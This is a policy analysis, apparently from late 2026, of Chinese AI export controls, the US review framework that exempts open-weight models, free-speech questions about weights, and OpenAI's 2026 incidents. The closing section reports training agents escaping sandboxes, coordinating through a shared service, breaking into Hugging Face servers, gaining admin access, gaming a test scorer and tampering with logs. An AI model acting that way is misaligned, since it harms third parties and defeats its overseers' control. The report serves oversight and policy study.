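| Foreign customers use it through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the control |
| A foreign customer receives the weights and runs them | Licence needed |
| The developer runs a copy on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but an automatic one may be available |
| A light version runs on customers' phones or computers | Outside the control |
| The developer publishes the weights for anyone | Automatic licence available |

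The first two rows show that the draft would control the technology itself but not its use. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the biomedical entries make a similar distinction, since they would ban selling ownership of certain reusable drug-development platforms but not supplying the technology needed for a specific drug.

The draft controls would cover private transfers as well as public ones. If a Chinese developer gave a copy of such a model to an early-access customer in France, as Mistral did with its retrained Llama 2, it would need a licence for that transfer, whether or not the model later leaked. A foreign engineer who opened the same weights in a Beijing office probably wouldn't trigger the control, because the weights would stay in the country. American law would generally treat equivalent access in the United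 States as a deemed export.

The exception for phones and computers is harder to explain, because it involves weights leaving China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that a compressed or distilled version reveals less than the full model, but they note that the ministry hasn't fully defined "lightweight" and advise companies not to rely on the label. A compressed model can still be very capable. The exception is presumably meant to let Chinese companies keep selling phones, cars and computers with AI built in.

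Users could also still distill a model through hosted access, as they could under the US rule of 2025. Many Chinese developers already publish their models, so they may mind this less than American developers do.

The ministry's statement on APIs and apps refers to restricted models, which need a licence. It leaves unclear whether a company could offer foreigners online access to a model banned from export, such as one trained on core data.

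### Publishing weights for the first time

The draft exempts AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases, academic papers or similar means, so people abroad can keep using and modifying Chinese models they have already downloaded. It treats technology that a company is about to publish differently.

Publishing a new restricted model would still count as exporting it, but the company could use an automatic licence. According to the English version of the ministry's statement in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, such exports can go ahead "upon registration". The ministry promises the same treatment for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

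The draft gives the government a say before publication, which the US rule didn't. The developer would have to tell the ministry first, and the exemption for public technology would apply only after that.

According to Akin, the public-domain exemption also covers banned AI technology. A banned model might therefore become exempt if someone leaked it. Officials might argue that a theft isn't an open-source release, but stopping further exports would achieve little once anyone could download the file.

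ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the new catalogue takes effect, so the draft could temporarily increase releases of models that it would later control.

### A registration duty that already applies

The licence requirements are only proposals, but Announcement 48 also created a temporary registration duty that took effect on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting one of the 40 listed technologies must first register on the Commerce Ministry's online platform. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

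The duty applies in three situations, and the ministry can add others:

- A company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- A company licenses technology in China for use abroad, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal say includes licensing model weights.
- The owner or controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity.

Exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October also need registration. A company that signed a contract in August to deliver weights in three stages would have to register if one stage remained.

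ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the catalogue came with a temporary system like this. It connects the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. The deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. The registration form covers the recipient, the end use and the technology's secrecy grade. It also covers exports made without a contract, possibly to include open releases, since a developer that uploads weights usually signs no contract with the people who download them.

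The announcement describes registration, which is not a licence, mainly as a way to learn about export demand and guard against risks. Akin still considers it unsettled which activities companies must register.

The first reported registrations came within a week. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had completed the process. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, Stan (2026) translates the post as saying that they had "obtained" rights to release models openly and license them overseas. The Chinese wording in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* is closer in meaning to their having registered and then completed the releases and licensing. That fits a registration system better, because the companies didn't yet need permission.

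Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and Stan's outlet hadn't verified the post. The post shows how the government wanted companies to understand the rules, but it is weaker evidence about how the process works. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters at the time, so if it did register, it may have done so because of the ranking test or as a precaution.

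### What developers have done since

On 17 November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, so this was a noticeable change for people who build on them.

The timing doesn't show that the draft caused Alibaba to keep its flagship closed. Alibaba could have used the promised automatic licence, or registered and published as DeepSeek reportedly did. It also has a commercial reason to keep the model closed, since customers who can't download it have to pay someone for access. Officials may have pressured the company privately, but Ding and Anderson don't report that they did.

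Other developers changed what their models could do. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These changes fit the proposed ban on AI tools for attacking important systems, but again there are other explanations. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Z.AI had carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared.

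Moonshot also seems to have kept publishing weights. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* describes a 12 November analysis in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, looked for traces of particular chips in published Chinese weights, including those of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese companies have therefore not all stopped releasing their strong models, whatever Alibaba's reasons were.

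The public consultation closed on 15 November. The catalogue doesn't appear to have been final by early December, since Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes a proposal, though the law firm may have written it some time earlier. If the catalogue still isn't final, companies have to register exports but don't yet need the new licences.

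### A brake on open weights or a power in reserve?

Some analysts expect the controls to slow the spread of Chinese models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) quotes Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who says the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies. These partnerships matter because many businesses want to use an open model without running the hardware themselves. Colville also says it is unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

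AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美AI角力 美科企連署呼籲推動開放權重AI模型的發展*, regulators were considering a plan to stop foreigners from downloading weights while still letting them use models through the cloud. The October draft also distinguishes between weights and online access, but it would let open releases continue, at least for now.

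In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke sees the draft mainly as a warning that Beijing could cut off the supply later. The quick registrations and the promise of automatic licences fit this interpretation. Open models have also helped China by putting its technology into products around the world, and President Xi Jinping called in July for more openness as well as more security.

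Webster's article, written before the draft, raises a difficulty for this second view. He points out that the government could already stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. The draft would add a regular licensing procedure, which would give the government advance notice of important releases and a specific legal ground for refusing them.

On the evidence so far, the draft looks more like preparation for future limits than an attempt to end open releases now. It could still have some effect before officials refuse anyone a licence, because a company that plans to publish a model in two years can't be sure the licence will still be automatic, and a foreign business choosing a model today may have the same worry. If Alibaba wanted to publish its planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, they would be an early test, because they would clearly need a licence.

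## The White House review of 2026: closed models only

China's draft would give officials notice before a developer publishes the weights of a strong model. The United States set up a review of new models in the summer of 2026, but it is voluntary and, according to several news outlets, exempts open weights. The government therefore asks for an early look at closed models, which developers could still fix or withdraw after launch, but not at open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are published.

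### The order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about protecting government networks and infrastructure from cyberattacks. Section 3, which covers new models, gave several departments 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest ones.

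A model that scores above a certain threshold on the test becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes this decision after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
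- choose those partners together with the government.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the public usually gets it later still. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the practical delay to a public launch can therefore exceed 30 days. An earlier draft, which the White House shelved in May, had a 90-day window, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

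Section 3 also says that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This limits what officials can do under that section, but not what they can do under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Cooperation could be demanding even without a legal order. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in June to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, with the government approving each customer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he didn't want to work this way in the long term.

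The order has no compute threshold, which avoids several problems in the European and Californian rules. A small model distilled from a larger one would be covered if it was good enough at hacking, however little compute its training took. But the test covers only cyber abilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't bring a model under the order. And because the test is classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

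The order doesn't define "AI model" or "release", and it doesn't mention open weights. A developer could presumably submit a checkpoint for review, since the framework covers models under development. The order doesn't specify whether officials should test a base model as it is or after further training.

### What reporters learned about the framework

Officials completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed this but gave no details. The administration discussed the framework privately with technology companies on 4 August. Most public information about its scope comes from anonymous sources.

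The Wall Street Journal's report was the most specific about American models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote that the framework calls for review of only closed American models that rank among the best on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks. Open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia are exempt. Ramkumar's sources expected the review to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought that SpaceX and Meta might fall outside it. They warned that companies and the White House could disagree about which models are "state-of-the-art".

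*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that the White House told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing. POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the policy wouldn't apply to open-source or open-weight models, without distinguishing between countries. Axios also reported that the review would cover only closed models, according to an AFP story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

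These accounts are consistent, and together they imply that the review exempts open models from both countries. If Ramkumar's wording is exact, the review also excludes closed Chinese models.

The table compares the order with the framework as these outlets describe it. All the models in it have leading cyber abilities.

| Case | The June order | The reported August framework |
|---|---|---|
| A US company plans to host the model | Could be covered | Reviewed if the company agrees |
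| A US company plans to publish the weights | Could be covered | Exempt |
| A Chinese company publishes the weights | Could be covered | Exempt |
| A US company trains downloaded weights further and hosts the result | Could be covered | The finished model is reviewed if the company agrees, but not the weights it started from |
| A US company keeps the model for internal use | The company can ask if it is covered, but the 30 days depend on a planned release | Unclear |

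The fourth case is close to what Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although nobody has claimed that Composer 2 had leading hacking abilities.

The framework's definition of "open" could also matter a great deal. The EU's definition depends on whether the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model. If the American definition depends only on whether people can download the weights, a model with a restrictive licence could count as open. It is also unclear what happens when a company hosts a model and publishes its weights on the same day.

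*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported on 5 August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy favoured the largest laboratories, which had seen the rules. Officials had generally not given smaller and open-source developers a preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still private, and the White House doesn't seem to have released it since.

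### Why exempt the models nobody can recall?

The administration hasn't published its reasons. The AFP story in The Standard suggests that it wanted to help American companies compete with China and quotes Trump as saying that restrictions mustn't leave the country in second place. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also said in August that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

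American open models face strong competition from Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5 per cent. It also reports that by April 2026 Chinese laboratories handled over 45 per cent of weekly traffic, measured in tokens, on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models. A review that delayed American open models but not Chinese ones might encourage more developers to switch.

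Another, more practical argument for reviewing hosted models is that the government can still ask for changes to them after launch, but can ask for little once a model's weights are public. An agency that wants to keep working with developers would therefore get more from reviewing hosted models.

The main objection to the exemption is that a developer can often fix what a review misses in a hosted model, but not in published weights, so the 30 days before release matter more for open models. A review of an open model would also have to test it with its refusals removed.

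The exemption could also lead an American developer that didn't want a review to publish its weights instead of hosting the model. Few leading companies would give up their main product to avoid a voluntary 30-day check, but the exemption might matter to a company that was undecided about publishing.

In comments quoted by The Standard, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objects that a voluntary framework for closed models puts all the uncertainty on a few companies. He adds that the country still has no statutory review process.

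The best defence of the exemption is that open models are weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best open models are about six months behind the closed frontier. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, people have about six months to prepare before an open model has it too. According to the post, publishing ever stronger weights is probably not sustainable in the long run, but there is no need for an immediate ban.

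This argument is reasonable for now, but it depends on how far behind open models are. The Manhattan Institute cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best open Chinese models are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Preparing also means fixing vulnerable software, which rural hospitals and small water companies may not manage in four months.

### Kimi K3 as a test

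In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Bloomberg described it as part of a wave of Chinese open systems that rivalled leading American ones, and reported that it shook investors' confidence in America's lead. Officials finished the framework a few weeks later, so K3 is a useful test of what the exemption changes.

The exemption for open weights made almost no practical difference for K3. Even if the framework had been ready in June and had covered open weights, Moonshot would have had no duty to take part, and as a Beijing company it seems unlikely to have handed an unreleased model to the NSA. A mandatory American rule couldn't easily have stopped it from publishing in China either.

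The government could still test K3 after its release by downloading it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. According to the Manhattan Institute, it found that the most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Tests like this can warn users and help defenders, but they come too late to affect the release.

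The exemption matters much more for a comparable American model. Nvidia and Meta already attend meetings at the White House and would find it awkward to refuse a review. If either planned to publish a model as strong as K3, the government could probably get 30 days to review it by asking, but under the reported framework it wouldn't ask.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. If he is right, a government review of a closed model protects less than it seems to, because someone can copy some of the model's abilities into weights that nobody reviews.

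The dates give some reason to be cautious about this accusation. Fable 5 was publicly available for three days in June and then again from 1 July, so unless Moonshot had access some other way, it had only a short time to collect answers before K3's release. That may still have been enough, since DeepSeek's distilled models needed only 800,000 examples.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that both complaints, about fraudulent API access and smuggled chips, concern how Moonshot made the model, not the publication of its weights. Better account checks and chip controls would address them more directly than a review of open models.

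The same article criticises a different argument by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. His objection is economic, so testing open-weight models before release wouldn't address it.

### Three proposals for open weights

On 24 July a group of companies and organisations published a joint letter in favour of open weights. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. By August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 200, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. EleutherAI, which made Pythia, also signed, but Anthropic isn't on either list.

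The letter argues that open weights let small companies and universities use advanced AI without training their own models, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many researchers look for flaws. It also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, but accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a problem. The signatories want the government to expand access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions".

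Their security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The Manhattan Institute gives the example of Hugging Face, which was investigating an attack on its systems in July when the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face then installed the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used that to complete the investigation.

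The letter acknowledges the main risk, which is that developers lose control of weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still argues that the government shouldn't prohibit open weights, but that position leaves room for a short test before publication, and the letter lists rigorous evaluation among the benefits of openness. However, it calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a poor fit for open weights because by the time a harm is demonstrated, it is too late to withdraw the model. Many signatories also have a commercial interest, since they sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

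Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Bloomberg describes the exemption for open models as a setback for him. His proposal is much stricter than the June order but would not ban open models, since developers could still publish weights that passed review. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit if its open competitors faced delays, though the proposal would subject its own models to the same review.

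Leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory accepting this protection be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

The proposal would give American developers stronger open models and would test those models before release, which the August framework does not do. The institute admits that the target is narrow, because the models must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. The evaluation would apply only to companies that wanted the antitrust protection. A company that already published its weights and did not want to cooperate with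 rivals could keep doing so without an evaluation.

### Are weights speech?

A mandatory review of open weights would raise a free-speech question under the First Amendment that a voluntary review mostly avoids. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require the government's permission before publication. If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint.

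The best-known precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but American export rules required a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court found the restrictions unconstitutional. According to SAN, the court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never finished because the government had relaxed its rules. The case is influential, but it never produced a final appellate decision.

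Weights also differ from Snuffle's source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on sharing dangerous weights concerns what the weights do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code.

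Another essay on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, takes the opposite view. It argues that language models have a good claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, made from human language. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, under which the government must show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The essay concedes that its claim is contestable and that courts would uphold some regulation.

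Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for a rule based on a model's hacking ability, since people download such a model to use it and nobody reads its weights. The opposing argument would be stronger against a rule based on a model's political opinions. A paper explaining how to train a model is much more clearly speech than the model's weights are, so the government would find it harder to restrict DeepSeek's account of R1's training than R1's weights.

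Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections, and that lawmakers needn't wait for courts to decide whether weights are speech. When a licence affects speech, these protections normally include clear standards for approval or refusal, a quick decision, access to a court and a requirement that the government justify a refusal.

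The June order would meet these standards poorly if Congress made it compulsory without changing it. Its benchmark is classified and the framework is private, so a developer couldn't read the standard it had to meet or easily challenge the result in court. The 30-day limit fits these standards best.

Officials could also struggle to find the legal power for a compulsory review. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government with limited legal options for regulating open-weight models. For example, since the 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. That makes it riskier for an agency to base a new kind of control on an old statute.

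### Could the government enforce a ban?

Bloomberg reports that some officials in Washington have considered restrictions on open-weight models. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

The answer depends on whom the ban applies to. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that studied open weights after President Biden's 2023 order on AI, listed several restrictions the government could impose: prohibiting wide distribution of weights, controlling their export, licensing the firms that receive them, or making developers release models to gradually larger groups.

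A ban on publication by American companies would be fairly easy to enforce, because only a few of them can train a leading model and the government knows which ones they are. But it would not affect K3 or the Chinese models that people have already downloaded. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone.

The government could instead order American websites and cloud companies to stop offering Chinese weights. Most ordinary businesses would then stop using them, because they want a reliable supplier and would obey the law. Someone planning a cyberattack could still get a copy from a foreign site or a file-sharing network. The ban would therefore probably reduce legitimate use much more than malicious use.

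A ban could also harm digital sovereignty. Foreign governments and companies often want open weights so that they don't have to depend on an American provider, which could cut them off as Anthropic had to do in June. If American companies couldn't publish weights, those customers would have more reason to choose Chinese models.

A review before publication would avoid some of these problems because it would restrict only the models that fail. But it has the same weakness with foreign developers, and it is useful only if officials are willing to act on a bad result.

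### Congress and the accord

As of early December 2026, Congress doesn't appear to have passed any law requiring a review of open weights. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, discusses the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced by early July. The bill defines the models it covers by their capabilities, which thezvi considers a good idea in theory but tricky in practice. Requiring incident reports could help the government learn about dangerous models, but it wouldn't check them before publication. This bill doesn't appear to have become law either.

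The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, covers foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, so it wouldn't create a review of downloadable models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers largely regulate themselves. According to Bloomberg, the proposal would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. In August it was still unclear whether it would become part of the June order's framework.

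The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an accord that Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, check those controls internally, hire outside auditors and have independent board committees review the results. The accord has no formal means of enforcement.

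Several signatories, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, develop open-weight models, so the accord affects some companies whose open releases are exempt from the August framework. Their auditors could review how they test a model before publishing it, but a promise to monitor a model during deployment means much less once people can run their own copies.

On 3 December officials and the companies set deadlines for some of these steps: an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI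 Responsibility Accord* (2026).

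## Harm before release: the incidents of 2026

In its framework, the White House asks for an early look at closed models that a company plans to release. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible. Nobody outside the company held the model's weights or could use it through an account.

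### The July intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this research model Internal Model 1 (IM1). It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models, and OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning in May and June. During this training, the model carries out computer tasks in which it can run code and use tools, so it can affect other systems long before training is complete. OpenAI runs these tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It had not enabled internet access or contact between agents for many of the tasks.

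The agents got around both restrictions. On 12 May one left a message for others in an internal service that many sandboxes shared, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. The shared service had an outage in early July, but the people who dealt with it didn't know how much the agents' activity mattered. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

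The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its products have, to learn what its models could do. There were 198 exercises that none of them had solved, and agents stuck on these rarely gave up. They set up a new message board and began looking for answers on other companies' systems. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

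Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to pass, so the break-in earned them no extra points.

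OpenAI set those dates as the scope of the incident. The dates leave out the training runs in May and June, and most of the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. The company told Hugging Face and publicly announced the link on 21 July.

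Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which called the unnamed model "pre-release". By August OpenAI was describing it as internal-only. The wording could decide whether a rule applies, because the EU's early duties arguably cover only models that a company intends to market, and the American 30-day review depends on a planned release. In both cases the developer sets its own plans and can change them.

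### One model in use, another still in training

The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, it described a different problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, an unreleased model built for long tasks had misbehaved in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and later restored limited access. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model posted some test results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI seems to have disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened.

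The September incident began even earlier in a model's development. On 20 September, a research model still in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an agent reaching a public chatbot service during a training task. No finished model existed yet, so the system that reached the internet was, in effect, an intermediate checkpoint.

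OpenAI responded much faster than in July. Its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### What shelving GPT-6.1 Astra settled

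In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, because it had failed internal safety tests. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. She said OpenAI wants internal development to be safe too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

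OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. That fits OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards.

The decision protected customers from this version of the model. It didn't determine which employees could use the model or what the model could reach on the company's network, and the weights still needed protection from theft. OpenAI could also train another assistant from the same base and release it under a different name. That may be the right thing to do if further training fixes the problem, but things can also go wrong during that training.

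A release decision is even less useful for a model like IM1, because a company never has to make that decision about a model it doesn't plan to release.

### Which rule would have applied beforehand?

The table asks which scope triggers could have brought a rule into force before each event.

| Event | Start of training | Testing | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July intrusion at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Only if testing counts as use | No |
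| Test results posted on GitHub | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI's tests missed the problem | Yes | No |
| September training run | Yes | Only if the rule covers tests during training | Probably not | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (no reported harm to outsiders) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if employees used it | Yes, if the rule covers planned releases |

Rules that cover internal use can still exclude training and evaluation. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered a developer's use of its own model but made an exception for both, so its conditions on use wouldn't have applied to the July test. Its requirement to write a safety protocol before training would have applied if IM1 was large and expensive enough.

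OpenAI's policies had a similar gap. In its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", but only for models at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI concluded on 7 August, after the intrusion, that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, so the stricter rule may not have applied to IM1. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with Californian and EU law, covers models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around human oversight.

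The start of training is the only trigger that clearly comes before all four events. But a rule that only made OpenAI announce its training runs would not have kept the agents in their sandboxes. The rule would also have to require isolation and monitoring, and give someone the authority to stop a run.

### Preventing harm and reporting it

SB 53's duties on internal use were already in force in July. But only one science adviser reviews the confidential summaries that developers send to California, according to Transformer. The law also sets no minimum standard for safety measures.

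Mackenzie Arnold, an AI policy researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks the intrusion seemingly wouldn't be reportable under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Nobody was injured, and California's reporting category for models that deceive their developers applies only if there is a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Investigators found that agents had tried to tamper with logs. A regulator could call that deception, but would still have to show the higher risk.

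A stricter reporting duty probably wouldn't have brought the news out sooner. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and said so publicly a day later, well within even New York's 72-hour limit. The delay was in identifying the agents, which took OpenAI nine days from the start of the break-in. By then Hugging Face had already contained the attack and announced it.

A duty to report near misses would have been more useful. If OpenAI had been required to tell a regulator in late May that agents in training had reached the internet without permission, someone outside the company could have asked questions about six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who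 Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees told executives months earlier that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

That exchange is a strong argument for rules from outside, because the pressure to release a product affected the safety of work done well before the release.

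### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to justify developing a system as well as deploying it.

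On 28 September OpenAI adopted much of this idea. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

A summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains OpenAI's procedure. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another employee looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges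 a high-priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings when the investigation ends.

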